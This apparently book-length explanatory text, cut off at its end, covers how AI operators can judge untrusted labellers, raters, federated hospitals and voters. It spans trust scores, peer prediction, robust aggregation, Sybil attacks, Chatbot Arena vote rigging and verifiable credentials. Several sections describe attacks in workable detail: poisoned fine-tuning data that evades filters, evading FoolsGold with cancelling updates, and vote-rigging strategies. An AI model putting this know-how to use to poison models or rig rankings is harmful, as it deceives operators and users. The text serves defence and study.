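Lockhart and colleagues tested this with five simulated contributors. The reliable ones always gave the true label, and the noisy ones gave a random label. The confused ones always made the same substitutions, for example labelling every medical email as computer graphics. They labelled about 2,300 emails in four categories and 6,100 news articles in ten. The classifier first learned from one correctly labelled batch, then went through nine more batches with the contributors' labels. The researchers ran each experiment 100 times.

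One noisy contributor in five did little harm, even without a filter. With four noisy contributors, the threshold version clearly helped on the news articles but made almost no difference on the emails. A single confused contributor did much more damage, presumably because his errors, unlike random ones, didn't cancel out. The version that used the average removed this damage completely on the news articles and partly on the emails.

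On the emails, the filter sometimes did worse than no filter. The researchers suspect that the classifier made early mistakes that conflicted with a reliable contributor's labels, so that contributor got a low score. The filter would then have rejected the labels needed to correct those mistakes, possibly until the end of the run.

A trust score based on how often a contributor agrees with the classifier catches random labelling but misses a targeted attack. If the classifier labels 80% of referral letters correctly, a nurse who always gives the true label scores 0.80. An attacker who lies about only 2% of letters, all of which the classifier gets right, scores 0.78. That difference is hard to distinguish from the variation among honest nurses, who differ in skill and in the letters they receive. Even after 1,000 labels, chance alone typically moves an honest nurse's score by more than one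 percentage point either way. Someone who labels at random is easier to detect, because they score only 0.50.

A nurse who never reads the letters and accepts whatever the classifier suggests gets the highest score, 1.00, because Lockhart and colleagues treat silence as agreement. If four of the five nurses do this and the fifth corrects every mistake, the average is 0.96 and the system rejects the fifth nurse's labels, so the classifier learns only from its own output. A specialist who receives the hardest letters would also look unreliable. If the classifier gets only 60% of her letters right, she scores 0.60 even if she labels every letter correctly.

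The hospital could make better use of the disagreements by having a consultant check some of them. Out of 1,000 letters, the honest nurse disagrees with the classifier on 200 and is right every time. The attacker disagrees on 220, of which 20 are lies. A consultant who rereads 30 of these disagreements has a 94% chance of finding at least one lie, compared with 45% for 30 of the attacker's labels chosen at random. This wouldn't catch an attacker who leaves the classifier's mistakes uncorrected, because he agrees with the classifier on those letters.

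### When most raters collude

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, prove that an operator can pick out good items even if most raters are colluding, as long as the operator rates a few items itself. In their model, there are n raters, and the operator wants to find the best βn of n items, each with a quality between 0 and 1. At least a share α of the raters are reliable. The rest may coordinate and may know exactly how the reliable ones behave.

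Each rater rates up to k items chosen at random, and the operator rates k₀. Let ε be the loss of quality that the operator will tolerate. The theorem requires

k ≥ C₁ / (β × α³ × ε⁴)

k₀ ≥ C₂ × log( 1 / (α × β × ε) ) / (β × ε²)

where C₁ and C₂ are constants that the theorem doesn't specify. With probability of at least 99%, the operator can then find βn items whose average quality is at most ε below that of the true best βn. Neither k nor k₀ depends on n, so nobody has to do more work as the system grows.

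Two raters will rarely have rated the same items, so the method first estimates the missing ratings from the overall pattern. It then looks for groups of raters who agree with each other. The reliable raters roughly agree about which items are better, so they form one group containing a share α of the raters. There can be at most 1/α separate groups of this size. The operator rates a few random items itself and chooses the group whose preferences best match those ratings.

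The operator needs to rate some answers itself because the raters' scores may not be enough to identify who is honest. Suppose 40 out of 100 raters are honest and prefer answers A and B to answers C and D. Another 40 collude to rate C and D exactly as the honest raters rate A and B, and vice versa, with the same amount of random disagreement. If we swapped the names of the answers, the two groups would change places and the ratings would look the same. No calculation on these ratings can identify the honest group, so the operator has to compare them with its own. This wouldn't be necessary if more than half the raters were honest, since no other group could be as large.

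The theorem can require more ratings from each rater than is practical. Suppose 40% of raters are reliable, and the operator wants the better half of the items and accepts a loss of 0.2. If both constants are 1, the operator has to rate about 160 items, which is reasonable, but each rater has to rate about 20,000. Halving the share of reliable raters multiplies the number of items each rater has to rate by eight. Steinhardt and colleagues say that their figure for the raters is probably higher than necessary, while their figure for the operator is close to the minimum.

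A guarantee about average quality also does not rule out a targeted attack. With a loss of 0.2, 200 of 1,000 selected items could be worthless if the others were perfect. An attacker who only wants ten bad answers accepted could easily succeed.

The proof also assumes that reliable raters make independent errors and that the operator decides who rates what, but a chatbot's users choose their own questions.

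### Comparing sources with a reference set

Sometimes the contributor is a whole hospital or laboratory that supplies hundreds of records. Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, compare each such source with a small reference set and give it more or less weight in training. They define the discrepancy of source i as

dᵢ = the largest value, over all models h, of | error of h on source i − error of h on the reference set |

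If a hospital reverses all its labels, a model that is wrong on 10% of the reference set will be wrong on 90% of the hospital's records, so the discrepancy is at least 0.8. If every possible model does about equally well on both, the discrepancy is near zero. The operator then chooses weights wᵢ that add up to 1 and minimise

Σ wᵢ × dᵢ + λ × √( Σ wᵢ² / mᵢ )

where mᵢ is the number of records from source i. The first part favours sources that resemble the reference set, while the second favours using as much data as possible. If λ is very large, every record gets the same weight, and if λ is zero, only the closest source counts. The operator chooses λ by testing different values on the reference set.

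In one experiment, a model classified reviews of an Amazon product as positive or negative. The reference set had 100 reviews of that product, and the other sources were reviews of 956 other products. Training on the reference set alone gave an error of 30.1%, training on everything gave 31.2%, and the weighted method gave 28.9%, a small improvement.

The second experiment used animal photographs, with 500 in each of 59 sources and another 500 in a reference set. Konstantinov and Lampert deliberately spoiled some of the sources in six ways, such as shuffling the labels or blurring the pictures, and repeated this for 85 classification tasks. When they spoiled 50 of the 59 sources, the weighted method did significantly better in 468 of the 510 combinations of task and damage than training on everything, and it never did significantly worse. Methods based on the median failed once more than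 half the sources were bad.

However, all of this damage was obvious. A hospital that falsifies 2% of its labels changes any model's error on its data by at most two percentage points, so the false labels add at most 0.02 to the hospital's discrepancy. Chance alone moves the measured error of a model that is wrong 20% of the time by about four percentage points when the reference set has 100 records. The hospital would therefore keep almost all its weight.

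The method also can't distinguish false data from unusual data. A children's hospital whose labels are all correct might still get a low weight because its patients differ from those in the reference set. That would be sensible if the model were only for adults, but harmful if it were also for children.

### Paying people to tell the truth

Another approach is to give people a reason to report honestly. Peer prediction pays people according to how well their reports predict other people's, so the operator doesn't need to know the right answers. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) credits the idea to Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser.

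Suppose two nurses read the same letter. The hospital knows from experience that if one honestly thinks a letter is urgent, the other agrees 70% of the time. If one thinks it is routine, the other thinks it is urgent only 10% of the time. The hospital therefore converts nurse A's report into a forecast f that nurse B will report "urgent", which is 0.7 if A reports "urgent" and 0.1 if A reports "routine". It pays A

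1 − (o − f)²

where o is 1 if B reports "urgent" and 0 otherwise. A's payments are:

| | B reports urgent | B reports routine |
|---|---|---|
| A reports urgent | 0.91 | 0.51 |
| A reports routine | 0.19 | 0.99 |

If A thinks the letter is urgent and expects B to be honest, reporting "urgent" earns her 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.51 = 0.79 on average, and reporting "routine" earns 0.43. If she thinks it is routine, reporting "routine" earns 0.91 and reporting "urgent" earns 0.55. Honesty is therefore her best choice as long as B is honest too. Economists call this an equilibrium because neither nurse can gain by changing her behaviour alone.

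But honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. With these figures, honest nurses report 25% of letters as urgent and earn 0.88 on average. If both agree to report "routine" every time, they each earn 0.99 without having to read the letters. Neither has a reason to break the agreement, because reporting "urgent" would earn only 0.51.

Later payment rules remove this reward for always giving the same answer. *Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (2016) describes a rule by Dasgupta and Ghosh under which no equilibrium pays more than honesty, though one dishonest equilibrium pays the same. *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity* (2016) proves that, for a large class of rules, honesty can never pay strictly more than every scheme in which people agree to swap the labels and then report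 consistently. If everyone writes "urgent" for "routine" and the reverse, their reports agree just as well as before, a symmetry much like the one in the rating problem.

The usual name for such rules, "truthful", can therefore mislead. *Measurement Integrity in Peer Prediction* (2021) uses the word for rules that have an equilibrium in which everyone is honest, and reserves "dominantly truthful" for rules under which honesty is best whatever others do.

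The operator may do better to check some of the labels itself. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of rules, combining peer prediction with such checks takes more checks than paying people only for matching the truth on the checked items. Peer prediction has to make honesty more attractive than anything else the group could agree on, whereas direct checks only have to make it the best choice for each person individually.

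For example, the hospital could check 5% of letters and pay a bonus for each correct label it finds. A nurse who always writes "routine" is right on 75% of letters, while one who reads them might always be right. Reading raises the average bonus per letter by 0.05 × 0.25, or one eightieth of a full bonus. To make reading worthwhile, the bonus must therefore be worth more than 80 times the effort of reading a letter, but that threshold doesn't depend on what her colleagues do.

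Payments can make a lazy worker more careful, but they are unlikely to stop a saboteur who expects to gain more from sabotage than the hospital would pay.

### Filters that read the data

An operator could filter out suspicious contributions instead of scoring contributors. *Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) shows that poisoned data can survive such filtering even when the operator knows what to look for. The poisoned examples were short answers to ordinary requests, such as explaining a technical term, and were meant to make a model favour a particular person, country or religion. The researchers removed every answer in which they could detect that preference, but models trained on the remaining answers still acquired it.

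The filters worked well on several standard attacks, and in some cases caught every poisoned example. But on this data no filter flagged more than 6% of the examples, roughly the same share as in harmless data. One of the filters was a language model that the researchers had told exactly how the attack worked and what it promoted.

They also had another model rewrite every answer. Some of the resulting reductions were large, although they call them marginal. When asked to name its favourites, GPT-4.1 mini, one of the trained models, named Ronald Reagan 78% of the time without this defence and 24% with it. Models trained on clean data almost never named him. Rewriting therefore seems worthwhile, although it didn't stop the attack.

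An ordinary user would find it hard to carry out this attack. In the main experiments, every training example was poisoned, so the attacker is more like a company that supplies a whole dataset. The effect also depended on the share of poisoned examples, not their number. A set with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked about as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000. This differs from the pretraining experiments, where the number that mattered was 250 documents. Limiting how much data comes from any one supplier should therefore help.

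Draganov and colleagues planted preferences, not dangerous behaviour, and tested only supervised fine-tuning. They also didn't test whether human reviewers would notice anything the automated filters missed.

Questioning the trained models worked better than filtering the data. An AI judge flagged every test of a model with the planted preference as suspicious, but it also flagged 30% of tests of a clean model. The judge did much worse when the preference appeared only after a trigger.

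Scoring the contributor wouldn't necessarily help either. The poisoned answers could be correct, so their supplier could pass every test question, agree with honest colleagues, and earn a high trust score with the same data that carried the attack.

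## One attacker with many accounts

A trust score belongs to an account, and one person can have many accounts. An attacker whose account loses its good score can open another. One person's accounts can also agree with each other, which makes each look reliable to any method that compares people's labels. Capping the number of ratings per account doesn't help much either, since an attacker who wants to submit 200 false ratings under a cap of ten can open 20 accounts.

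In a Sybil attack, one attacker poses as many separate contributors. Douceur introduced the term in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) and argued that such attacks are practically always possible unless some authority vouches for people's identities.

### Why strangers can't prove they are different people

Douceur, a researcher at Microsoft, was writing about peer-to-peer networks, in which strangers' computers do work for each other. Such a network may store a file on several computers so that one dishonest owner can't destroy it. That protection disappears if one person owns all the computers, just as five labels on a referral letter count as only one if the same nurse gave them all.

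His model favours the defenders, because every message arrives and nobody can block the network or break the encryption. Its two main premises are that no authority vouches for identities and that participants know each other only through messages. Two newcomers can then show that they are separate only by doing something that one of them couldn't do alone. For example, the operator could send each a puzzle that takes an ordinary laptop a minute to solve, and allow one minute for the answer.

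This test would work if everyone had the same computing power and took the test at the same time. Relaxing either condition helps the attacker:

- **Unequal resources.** The puzzle has to be easy enough for the slowest honest laptop. An attacker with ρ times that laptop's power can solve ρ puzzles in the time allowed and so pass for ρ people. Someone with 100 laptops can pass for 100.
- **Tests at different times.** The attacker can solve one puzzle, register an account and start on the next. At one a minute, a single laptop can register 1,440 accounts a day. There is no limit to the total.

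A storage test partly solves the timing problem. The operator gives each newcomer a large, unique file and keeps asking for random excerpts, so the attacker can't reuse the space for the next identity. But the file has to fill most of the disk, which leaves honest users little room for anything else.

Members could also vouch for newcomers. Suppose the system admits anyone whom three existing members have accepted. Three colluders can then admit as many invented people as they like, and so can one attacker with enough computing power to obtain the first few accounts by solving puzzles. Even an attacker with one ordinary laptop can exploit members who test newcomers at different times, by showing a different identity to each group of three. If there are C honest members and a newcomer needs q vouchers, the attacker can obtain

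g = C / q, rounded down

identities. With 90 honest members and three vouchers, that is 30. To prevent this, all the members would have to run their tests at once, and the number of vouchers would have to exceed the number of attackers in the whole system. Douceur considers these conditions unrealistic for a large network.

The problem is much easier to solve if people can meet other than through messages. A hospital that interviews its nurses in person can see that they are different people. An authority also solves the problem, provided it gives each person exactly one identity. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* notes this requirement and points out that Douceur offers no method of ensuring it is met.

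Some systems rely on an authority without their designers realising it. For example, a website that limits votes per internet address depends on the organisations that allocate addresses. Douceur warns that an apparently unrelated change to the mechanism a system relies on can remove its protection. His example was a proposed privacy feature for internet addresses, which would have undermined a storage network that used those addresses to identify computers.

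### Rules that limit outliers

An operator who can't tell which contributors are real could try to limit what a group of false ones can do. In federated learning, this usually means robust aggregation, which replaces the average of the hospitals' updates with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. *Trustworthy Blockchain-based Federated Learning for Electronic Health Records* (Tertulino, Almeida and Alencar, 2026) describes three common rules. In the formulas below, n is the number of hospitals and wₖⱼ is the value hospital k sends for parameter j.

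The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value for each parameter separately:

new wⱼ = median(w₁ⱼ, w₂ⱼ, …, wₙⱼ)

The trimmed mean removes the b largest and the b smallest values for each parameter and averages the rest:

new wⱼ = (sum of the remaining values) / (n − 2b)

Suppose seven hospitals send values between 1.0 and 1.6 for one parameter. An attacker then takes over some of the hospitals, starting with the one that sent the highest value, and sends 100 from each instead. The trimmed mean in this example drops the two highest and two lowest values.

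| False values | The seven values | Average | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 1.5, 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.4, 100, 100 | 29.4 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 100, 100, 100 | 43.5 | 34.2 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 100, 100, 100, 100 | 57.6 | 67.1 | 100 |

The median withstands three false values but not four, because it needs an honest majority. The trimmed mean tolerates b attackers, and here b is two.

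Krum looks at whole updates instead of single parameters. The operator assumes that there are at most f attackers and gives each update the score

score(k) = Σ ‖wₖ − wᵢ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates closest to wₖ

Krum then adopts the update with the lowest score. An update surrounded by similar ones gets a low score. Krum requires n > 2f + 2, so it tolerates two attackers among seven hospitals, or 48 among 100. If the operator broke this rule by setting f to three with only seven hospitals, each score would cover just two neighbours. Three false hospitals that sent identical updates would then be each other's neighbours at a distance of zero, so they would get the lowest possible score and Krum would adopt one of their updates.

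Staying within these limits doesn't make the model safe. With three false values in the table, the attacker has pushed the result to 1.3, the highest of the four honest values. The effect can build up if they push in the same direction every round. Tertulino and colleagues note that carefully designed updates can defeat all three rules even when the attackers are a minority. The median may also ignore correct data from a children's hospital because its patients are unusual.

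More importantly, the limits apply to accounts, so if anyone can join the federation, an attacker who registers eight fake hospitals has a majority over the seven real ones. Ordinary averaging is even weaker because it gives more weight to hospitals with more records, and each hospital reports its own number. A single fake hospital could gain a large weight by claiming to have a million patient records.

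Another method, FLTrust, does not need an honest majority because it compares each update with one the operator computes from its own reference set. But that set has to represent the hospitals' patients, and the hospitals chose federated learning so that nobody would have to collect such data centrally.

### Contributors who are too alike

FoolsGold tries to recognise fake contributors by their similarity. It assumes that real hospitals have different patients and so push the model in different directions, while one attacker's accounts share a goal and push the same way. It adds up all the updates that each contributor has sent so far and compares the totals u and v of every pair by their cosine similarity:

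similarity = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

The cosine similarity of two contributors' updates is 1 if the updates point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. The method gives little weight to contributors whose updates are too similar to somebody else's. It doesn't assume that most contributors are honest, and it can spot a hundred identical fakes more easily than two.

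An attacker can get round FoolsGold by sending updates whose differences cancel out. Suppose a model has two parameters and the attacker wants to increase the first one. Two accounts that both send (1, 0) have a similarity of 1, so FoolsGold discounts them. If they send (1, 2) and (1, −2) instead, their similarity is −0.6, which is lower than it would be between many honest hospitals. Both pairs add up to (2, 0), so they have the same effect on the model. The varied updates are more than twice as long, so a cap on length would weaken them, but the attacker could make up for that with more accounts. When Tertulino and colleagues tried FoolsGold on hospital records, it stopped fake participants that resembled each other but not ones with varied updates.

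The method could also penalise two honest hospitals that serve similar patients.

### Votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena (now Arena) is a public website that ranks language models by users' votes. A user types a prompt, two models answer, and the user votes for the better answer before seeing the models' names. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use. It has the same problem as any operator that collects judgements from strangers, although the votes don't directly train a model.

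To favour one model, an attacker has to recognise its answers. Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, found this easy. They collected 50 answers from each of 22 models to the same prompts and trained a simple classifier on the words in these answers. With well-chosen prompts, it recognised most models more than 95% of the time.

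They then simulated an attack on about 1.7 million real votes. Moving one of the top five models up or down a place took between 163 and 3,125 false votes, and six of the eight possible moves took fewer than 1,000. The attacker needed many more prompts than votes, because the site picks the two models at random and the simulated attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be one of them. Raising the second-placed model to first took 696 votes but about 45,000 prompts.

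*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) simulates an attacker who wastes fewer prompts by voting on other models too. If the attacker's model usually beats model B, a false vote for B over a stronger model raises B's score, which makes the earlier wins against B count for more. In an idealised simulation with 20,000 new votes, where the attacker always knew which models had answered, this raised models by about ten places, compared with four for an attacker who voted only on the chosen model. In a smaller but more realistic simulation, where a classifier had to recognise 25 models, the average gain was three to five places, depending on whether the attacker had the past votes or only the public scores.

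Neither team cast false votes on the live site, but Min and colleagues collected real answers from it, and their classifier recognised between 22 and 30 out of every 30. Both teams reported the weakness in 2024, and the site's developers said at the time that they knew of no attempt to manipulate the ranking. The studies therefore show that false votes would change the ranking if the site counted them, but not how many would get past its defences.

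The rankings are sensitive to small changes in the votes, partly because models ranked near each other have almost equal scores. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the ranking, even if no one adds false votes.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) simulated attacks on a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. Up to 10,000 strategic votes raised models by as many as 20 places, and a gain of two or three places usually took fewer than 2,000 votes. They also added copies of models to the ranking, a kind of Sybil attack that multiplies candidates instead of voters. Some models rose by up to 15 places when the attacker added ten copies of another model that they often beat but their rivals didn't.

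In their simplest attack, the attacker picks a language in which a model is unusually good, writes prompts only in that language, and honestly votes for the better answer. A check for dishonest votes would not detect this.

### How the site responded

Arena already had bot detection, limits on how much each user could do, and a check for suspicious voters. After the researchers reported the problem, it began adding a login and reCAPTCHA, a test meant to tell people from programs. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, its policy as of April 2026, requires at least 1,000 votes before a model appears in the ranking. It also allows new models to be shown to users more often, which helps real users rate them sooner but gives an attacker more chances to vote on them. The policy mentions neither logins nor checks for false votes.

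Checks on voting patterns have limits. Huang and colleagues tested whether a user's votes were improbable for an honest person. This caught attackers who voted at random whenever their target model wasn't involved, but not those who followed the public ranking. The site could publish slightly false scores to catch these imitators, but that would make the ranking less accurate for everyone. Min and colleagues tried discarding any vote for a model whose chance of winning, estimated from past votes, was below 30%. Their attack still raised its target six or seven places, and the filter would also discard honest votes when such a model gave the better answer.

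Huang and colleagues therefore judge defences by how much they raise the cost of an attack. If an attack takes N actions and each account may perform m of them, it costs

(N / m, rounded up) × cost per account + N × cost per action + cost of the classifier

The classifier cost about $440. If the site sets no limits, the attacker needs only one account and has little else to pay for. If the site allows each account 20 prompts a day and the attacker has a month to submit 45,000, they need 75 accounts, which cost $750 at $10 each. This may not deter a company whose sales depend on the ranking.

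Refusing repeated prompts would make the attack much more expensive if the attacker had to train a new classifier for each prompt. Huang and colleagues estimate that this training costs about $2.20 per prompt, or $99,000 for this attack. That figure is probably too high, because Min and colleagues' classifier correctly identified the model, out of 25, about 79% of the time on prompts it hadn't seen before.

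People outside the AI industry may also have a reason to attack. Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*, a blog post from a company that sells bot detection, describes a market where people bet on which company will lead Arena's text ranking at noon on 31 December 2026. If manipulation raised the chance of winning a $10,000 payout from 20% to 70%, it would be worth $5,000 to the bettor, even if the fake votes were removed after the noon deadline.

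### Making extra accounts expensive

Most honest people need only one account, so a fee or check for each account mainly burdens attackers. But every check also keeps out some honest people, and attackers can buy most of what the checks require.

| Check | Honest people it hinders | How an attacker gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Limit per account | Frequent users | Spreads the work over more accounts |
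| Minimum account age | Newcomers | Opens accounts early or buys old ones |
| Payment | People without spare money or a bank card | Pays the fee or uses stolen cards |
| Phone number | People who share a phone or have none | Rents numbers to receive the codes |
| Identity document | People without valid papers or unwilling to show them | Uses forged or stolen papers, or pays their owners |
| Proof of being one distinct person | People the issuer can't enrol or mistakes for someone else | Pays real people to lend their credentials |

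A limit per account works only alongside another check, and it is hard to set. Huang and colleagues suggest basing it on honest users' normal activity, for example the median, but half of those users do more than the median.

A patient attacker can easily meet an account-age requirement. Castle describes how someone could keep a pool of old accounts with normal-looking histories and reuse it for many attacks, which spreads the effort of building it across them. The same requirement makes a newly hired nurse wait before she can correct an obvious mistake.

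A fee has to be small enough for honest volunteers, who gain little from contributing, but large enough to deter an attacker who may gain a lot. At $5 per account, the attacker with 20 accounts pays $100 to submit 200 false ratings. An operator could instead charge a refundable deposit and keep it if the user misbehaves. That costs honest users less, but someone has to decide what counts as misbehaviour, and a dissenting specialist could lose her deposit.

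Phone numbers and documents are more convenient for honest users, most of whom already have them. Documents are harder to get in bulk, but one person could still open two accounts, using a passport for one and a driving licence for the other. Identity checks can also change the data the operator collects. Huang and colleagues warn that people may use the site differently when they are no longer anonymous. For example, a patient might not ask a medical chatbot about an embarrassing symptom.

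A credential that proves its holder is one distinct person is meant to prevent duplicate accounts directly. An issuer checks each applicant, for instance against a population register or by scanning their face or eyes, and refuses anyone who already has a credential. The website can receive a code instead of the person's name. The code is always the same for that person on that website but different elsewhere, so a second account would show the same code.

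The issuer has to compare each applicant with everyone it has already enrolled, so even rare errors matter. If a scan wrongly matches two different people once in a billion comparisons, then with ten million people enrolled, about 1% of honest newcomers would match somebody and need another way to prove who they are. If the issuer requires a closer match to reduce these errors, more people can enrol twice.

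Such a credential still can't show who is using it. An attacker who pays 20 people $10 each to lend theirs can submit 200 false ratings for $200. Lenders risk losing their own access, which may deter some people, but someone who never meant to use the site loses nothing. Huang and colleagues accept that an attacker with enough money could hire real people to vote, and that no identity check would completely prevent this.

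Hospitals can prevent fake accounts more easily than public websites can, because they already know whom they employ. If every account belongs to someone on the payroll, a nurse can't create accounts for 20 invented colleagues, although she might use a computer that a real colleague left logged in. In federated learning, a similar check can establish that seven hospitals really exist. But if one company owns four of them, it controls enough of the updates to determine the median.

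### Real people can still be wrong

None of these checks shows whether a contribution is correct. The nurse who believes that a brief loss of vision can always wait would pass them, and so would the saboteur who mislabels one clinic's letters, because each is a real person with one account. The nine general practitioners with the same textbook would also all pass the strictest identity check.

Limiting each person to one account can't stop an attack that needs only one, such as a user submitting 200 false ratings when there is no cap. But it makes other limits more effective. With a reliable limit of one account per person and ten ratings per account, submitting those 200 ratings takes 19 accomplices, any of whom might reveal the attack. The hospital also knows how many people submitted a set of matching labels, although it can't tell whether they reached them independently.

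Giving each person one vote would also leave the heart specialist outvoted, and proof that she is a distinct person doesn't show that she is a cardiologist.

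## Authorising contributors by credential

Some authority already knows that the heart specialist is a cardiologist, so a hospital can ask her for proof and give her labels on heart cases more weight, instead of inferring her skill from how often nine generalists agree with her. A website with anonymous users can rarely do this, because nobody has examined them beforehand. But people use "trusted source" to mean several different things, and a credential establishes only some of them.

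### Five questions about a trusted source

An operator deciding whether to learn from someone has five things to find out:

1. Is this the person they claim to be?
2. Are they qualified?
3. May they contribute this kind of data?
4. Are they honest?
5. Is this particular contribution right?

A contributor can meet one of these conditions without meeting the next. The hospital's receptionist can log in under her own name, which identifies her, but she has no training in judging referrals. A dermatologist may have the same kind of medical licence as a cardiologist. If the system records only that she is a doctor, it will accept her labels on heart traces (recordings of the heart's electrical activity), although she may not have read one since medical school. A nurse who sabotages one clinic's letters has permission to correct them because that is part of the job. The nurse who believes that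 a brief loss of vision can always wait is authorised and honest, but wrong.

The dermatologist also needs a separate trust score for each subject. Suppose each item has two possible labels, and she is right about 97% of skin photographs but only 70% of heart traces. The best weight for her vote, log(p / (1 − p)), is then about 3.5 for skin and 0.85 for hearts. A system that applied her skin score to heart traces would give her heart labels about four times the best weight.

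A contributor without a credential may still be a reliable source. A patient has no licence, but knows better than any doctor how much their knee hurts. If the notes record "no pain" and the patient reports pain, a rule that always prefers the more qualified contributor will keep the wrong entry. The patient may still be mistaken about the cause, so the hospital could accept their account of the symptom but not their diagnosis. Similarly, a retired cardiologist whose registration has lapsed may still read heart traces better than most practising doctors.

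Permission should therefore depend on both the contributor and the contribution. The referral hospital might use rules like these:

| Contribution | Who may supply it | What the hospital checks |
|---|---|---|
| How bad a symptom is | The patient, or a carer acting for them | That the account belongs to this patient or carer |
| Whether a referral is urgent | Nurses and doctors who handle referrals | Employment and current registration |
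| What a heart trace shows | Cardiologists and others trained to read traces | Registration and specialist training |
| An update to a shared model | Hospitals in the federation | The hospital's own credential |

The checks in the last column cover identity, qualification and permission. Checking whether contributors are honest and their contributions correct requires other evidence, such as test questions, a second opinion or the patient's later diagnosis.

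### How a verifiable credential works

A verifiable credential is like a paper licence that a computer can check. It is a digitally signed statement about its holder, and others can check it without asking the issuer each time. *Verifiable Credentials Data Model v2.0* (Sporny, Longley and colleagues, 2025), the current web standard, describes three main roles. The issuer makes and signs the statement, the holder keeps it and presents it when needed, and the verifier decides whether to accept it. In the hospital's case, a medical board could be the issuer, the heart specialist the holder and the AI system's operator the verifier.

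The board signs the credential with a private key that only it has, and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. If the specialist changes "dermatologist" to "cardiologist" in her credential, the signature fails this check. She also can't sign a new credential herself, because she doesn't have the board's private key.

A valid signature is only part of what the verifier needs. Papadopoulos, Abramson and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy and Trust Redefined in Federated Machine Learning*, list five checks:

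1. The verifier finds the issuer's public key and uses it to check that nobody has altered the credential.
2. The holder proves that they know a secret number tied to the credential, without revealing the number. Someone who has only copied the file can't do this.
3. The verifier checks that this issuer has the authority to issue this kind of credential. Anyone can create a pair of keys and sign a statement that they are a cardiologist.
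4. The verifier checks a public registry to see whether the issuer has revoked the credential.
5. The verifier checks that the contents meet its own rules, including the dates between which the credential is valid.

Cryptography cannot establish an issuer's authority, which is a matter of policy. A university may be a good authority on who has a degree but not on who currently has a licence. Under the standard, each verifier decides which issuers to trust for which statements. Sporny and colleagues distinguish verifying a credential from establishing that its claims are true. If a licensing board has registered an impostor, the impostor's credential will still pass every cryptographic check.

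Expiry and revocation deal with changes after a credential is issued. Suppose the specialist's credential lasts from January to December and the board suspends her at the end of March. An operator that checks only the expiry date will accept her labels for another nine months. If it also checks the revocation registry, it will accept them only until the board updates the registry and the operator reads the update. The board could instead issue credentials that last a single day, which it would not need to revoke, but a breakdown in its computer system would stop every doctor from contributing the next morning.

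A credential can also describe data. Barclay, Preece and colleagues (2021), in *Providing Assurance and Scrutability on Shared Data and Machine Learning Models*, propose that scientists sign statements about the qualities of the datasets they share. The signature lets others hold the scientist accountable for the statement, but it doesn't make the statement true. Barclay and colleagues cite research that found many labelling errors in widely used published datasets.

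### The Edinburgh Napier prototype

Researchers at Edinburgh Napier University built an early system that uses these credentials to control who takes part in federated learning. *A Distributed Trust Framework for Privacy-Preserving Machine Learning* (Abramson, Hall and colleagues, 2020) describes the first version, and Papadopoulos and colleagues describe a rebuilt version with more security tests.

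The prototype checks the credentials of both hospitals and researchers. A false hospital could spoil the model with bad data, and a false researcher could send the hospitals a program that copies their patients' records instead of learning from them. Abramson and colleagues cite a British case from 2015 in which the Royal Free London NHS Trust gave patient records to the AI company DeepMind for an app that detects kidney failure. The Information Commissioner's Office later found the arrangement illegal. Both organisations were who they claimed to be, so checking their identities would not have prevented it.

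In the prototype, an NHS body vouches for hospitals and a regulator vouches for researchers. Abramson and colleagues suggest that Britain's Health Research Authority could take the regulator's role in practice. The participants connect as follows:

1. The regulator issues the researcher with a credential as an audited researcher.
2. The NHS body issues each hospital with a credential as a verified hospital.
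3. A hospital contacts the researcher, who asks for proof of its credential. The researcher's software checks that the proof comes from the NHS body, whose identifier it already knows, and then checks the signature.
4. The hospital asks for the researcher's credential and checks it in the same way.
5. Each puts the other on its list of trusted connections, and training begins over an encrypted channel.

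The training itself was simple. The researcher sent the model to one hospital, got it back, tested it and sent it to the next, so nobody had to combine updates.

All six participants, including the three hospitals, were separate programs on one computer, and the "mental health data" came from a public survey of tech workers' attitudes to mental health. The team divided the data into four parts, one for each hospital and one for the researcher's tests. In the first version, accuracy rose from 44% before training to 80% after all three hospitals took part. In the later version, the model reached about 69% with or without the encrypted channel. Papadopoulos and colleagues also list a model that classified every test record correctly before any training and fell to 57% afterwards, which is presumably an error. The team was not trying to build a good classifier, and these figures show only that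 a model can be trained over such connections.

To test security, the team created intruders without the right credentials, including some that had signed their own. The system rejected them. It also encrypted the traffic between participants, and the team intercepted this traffic but failed to recover anything about the data or the model.

Neither paper tests what happens when a credentialed hospital trains on false data, and both treat a hacked hospital or a hacked issuer as outside their scope. Revocation may not have been in use. In a logged exchange that Papadopoulos and colleagues reproduce, the credential contains only a hospital's name and a date, and the field for a revocation registry is empty.

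Abramson and colleagues write that the system addresses bad data from a "false" hospital, which fits the test, while the later paper changes this to a "malevolent" hospital. But a real hospital with bad intentions would have a valid credential and could join like any other. Both papers acknowledge elsewhere that the system makes poisoning less likely but doesn't prevent it.

### Ten real hospitals and fifteen false ones

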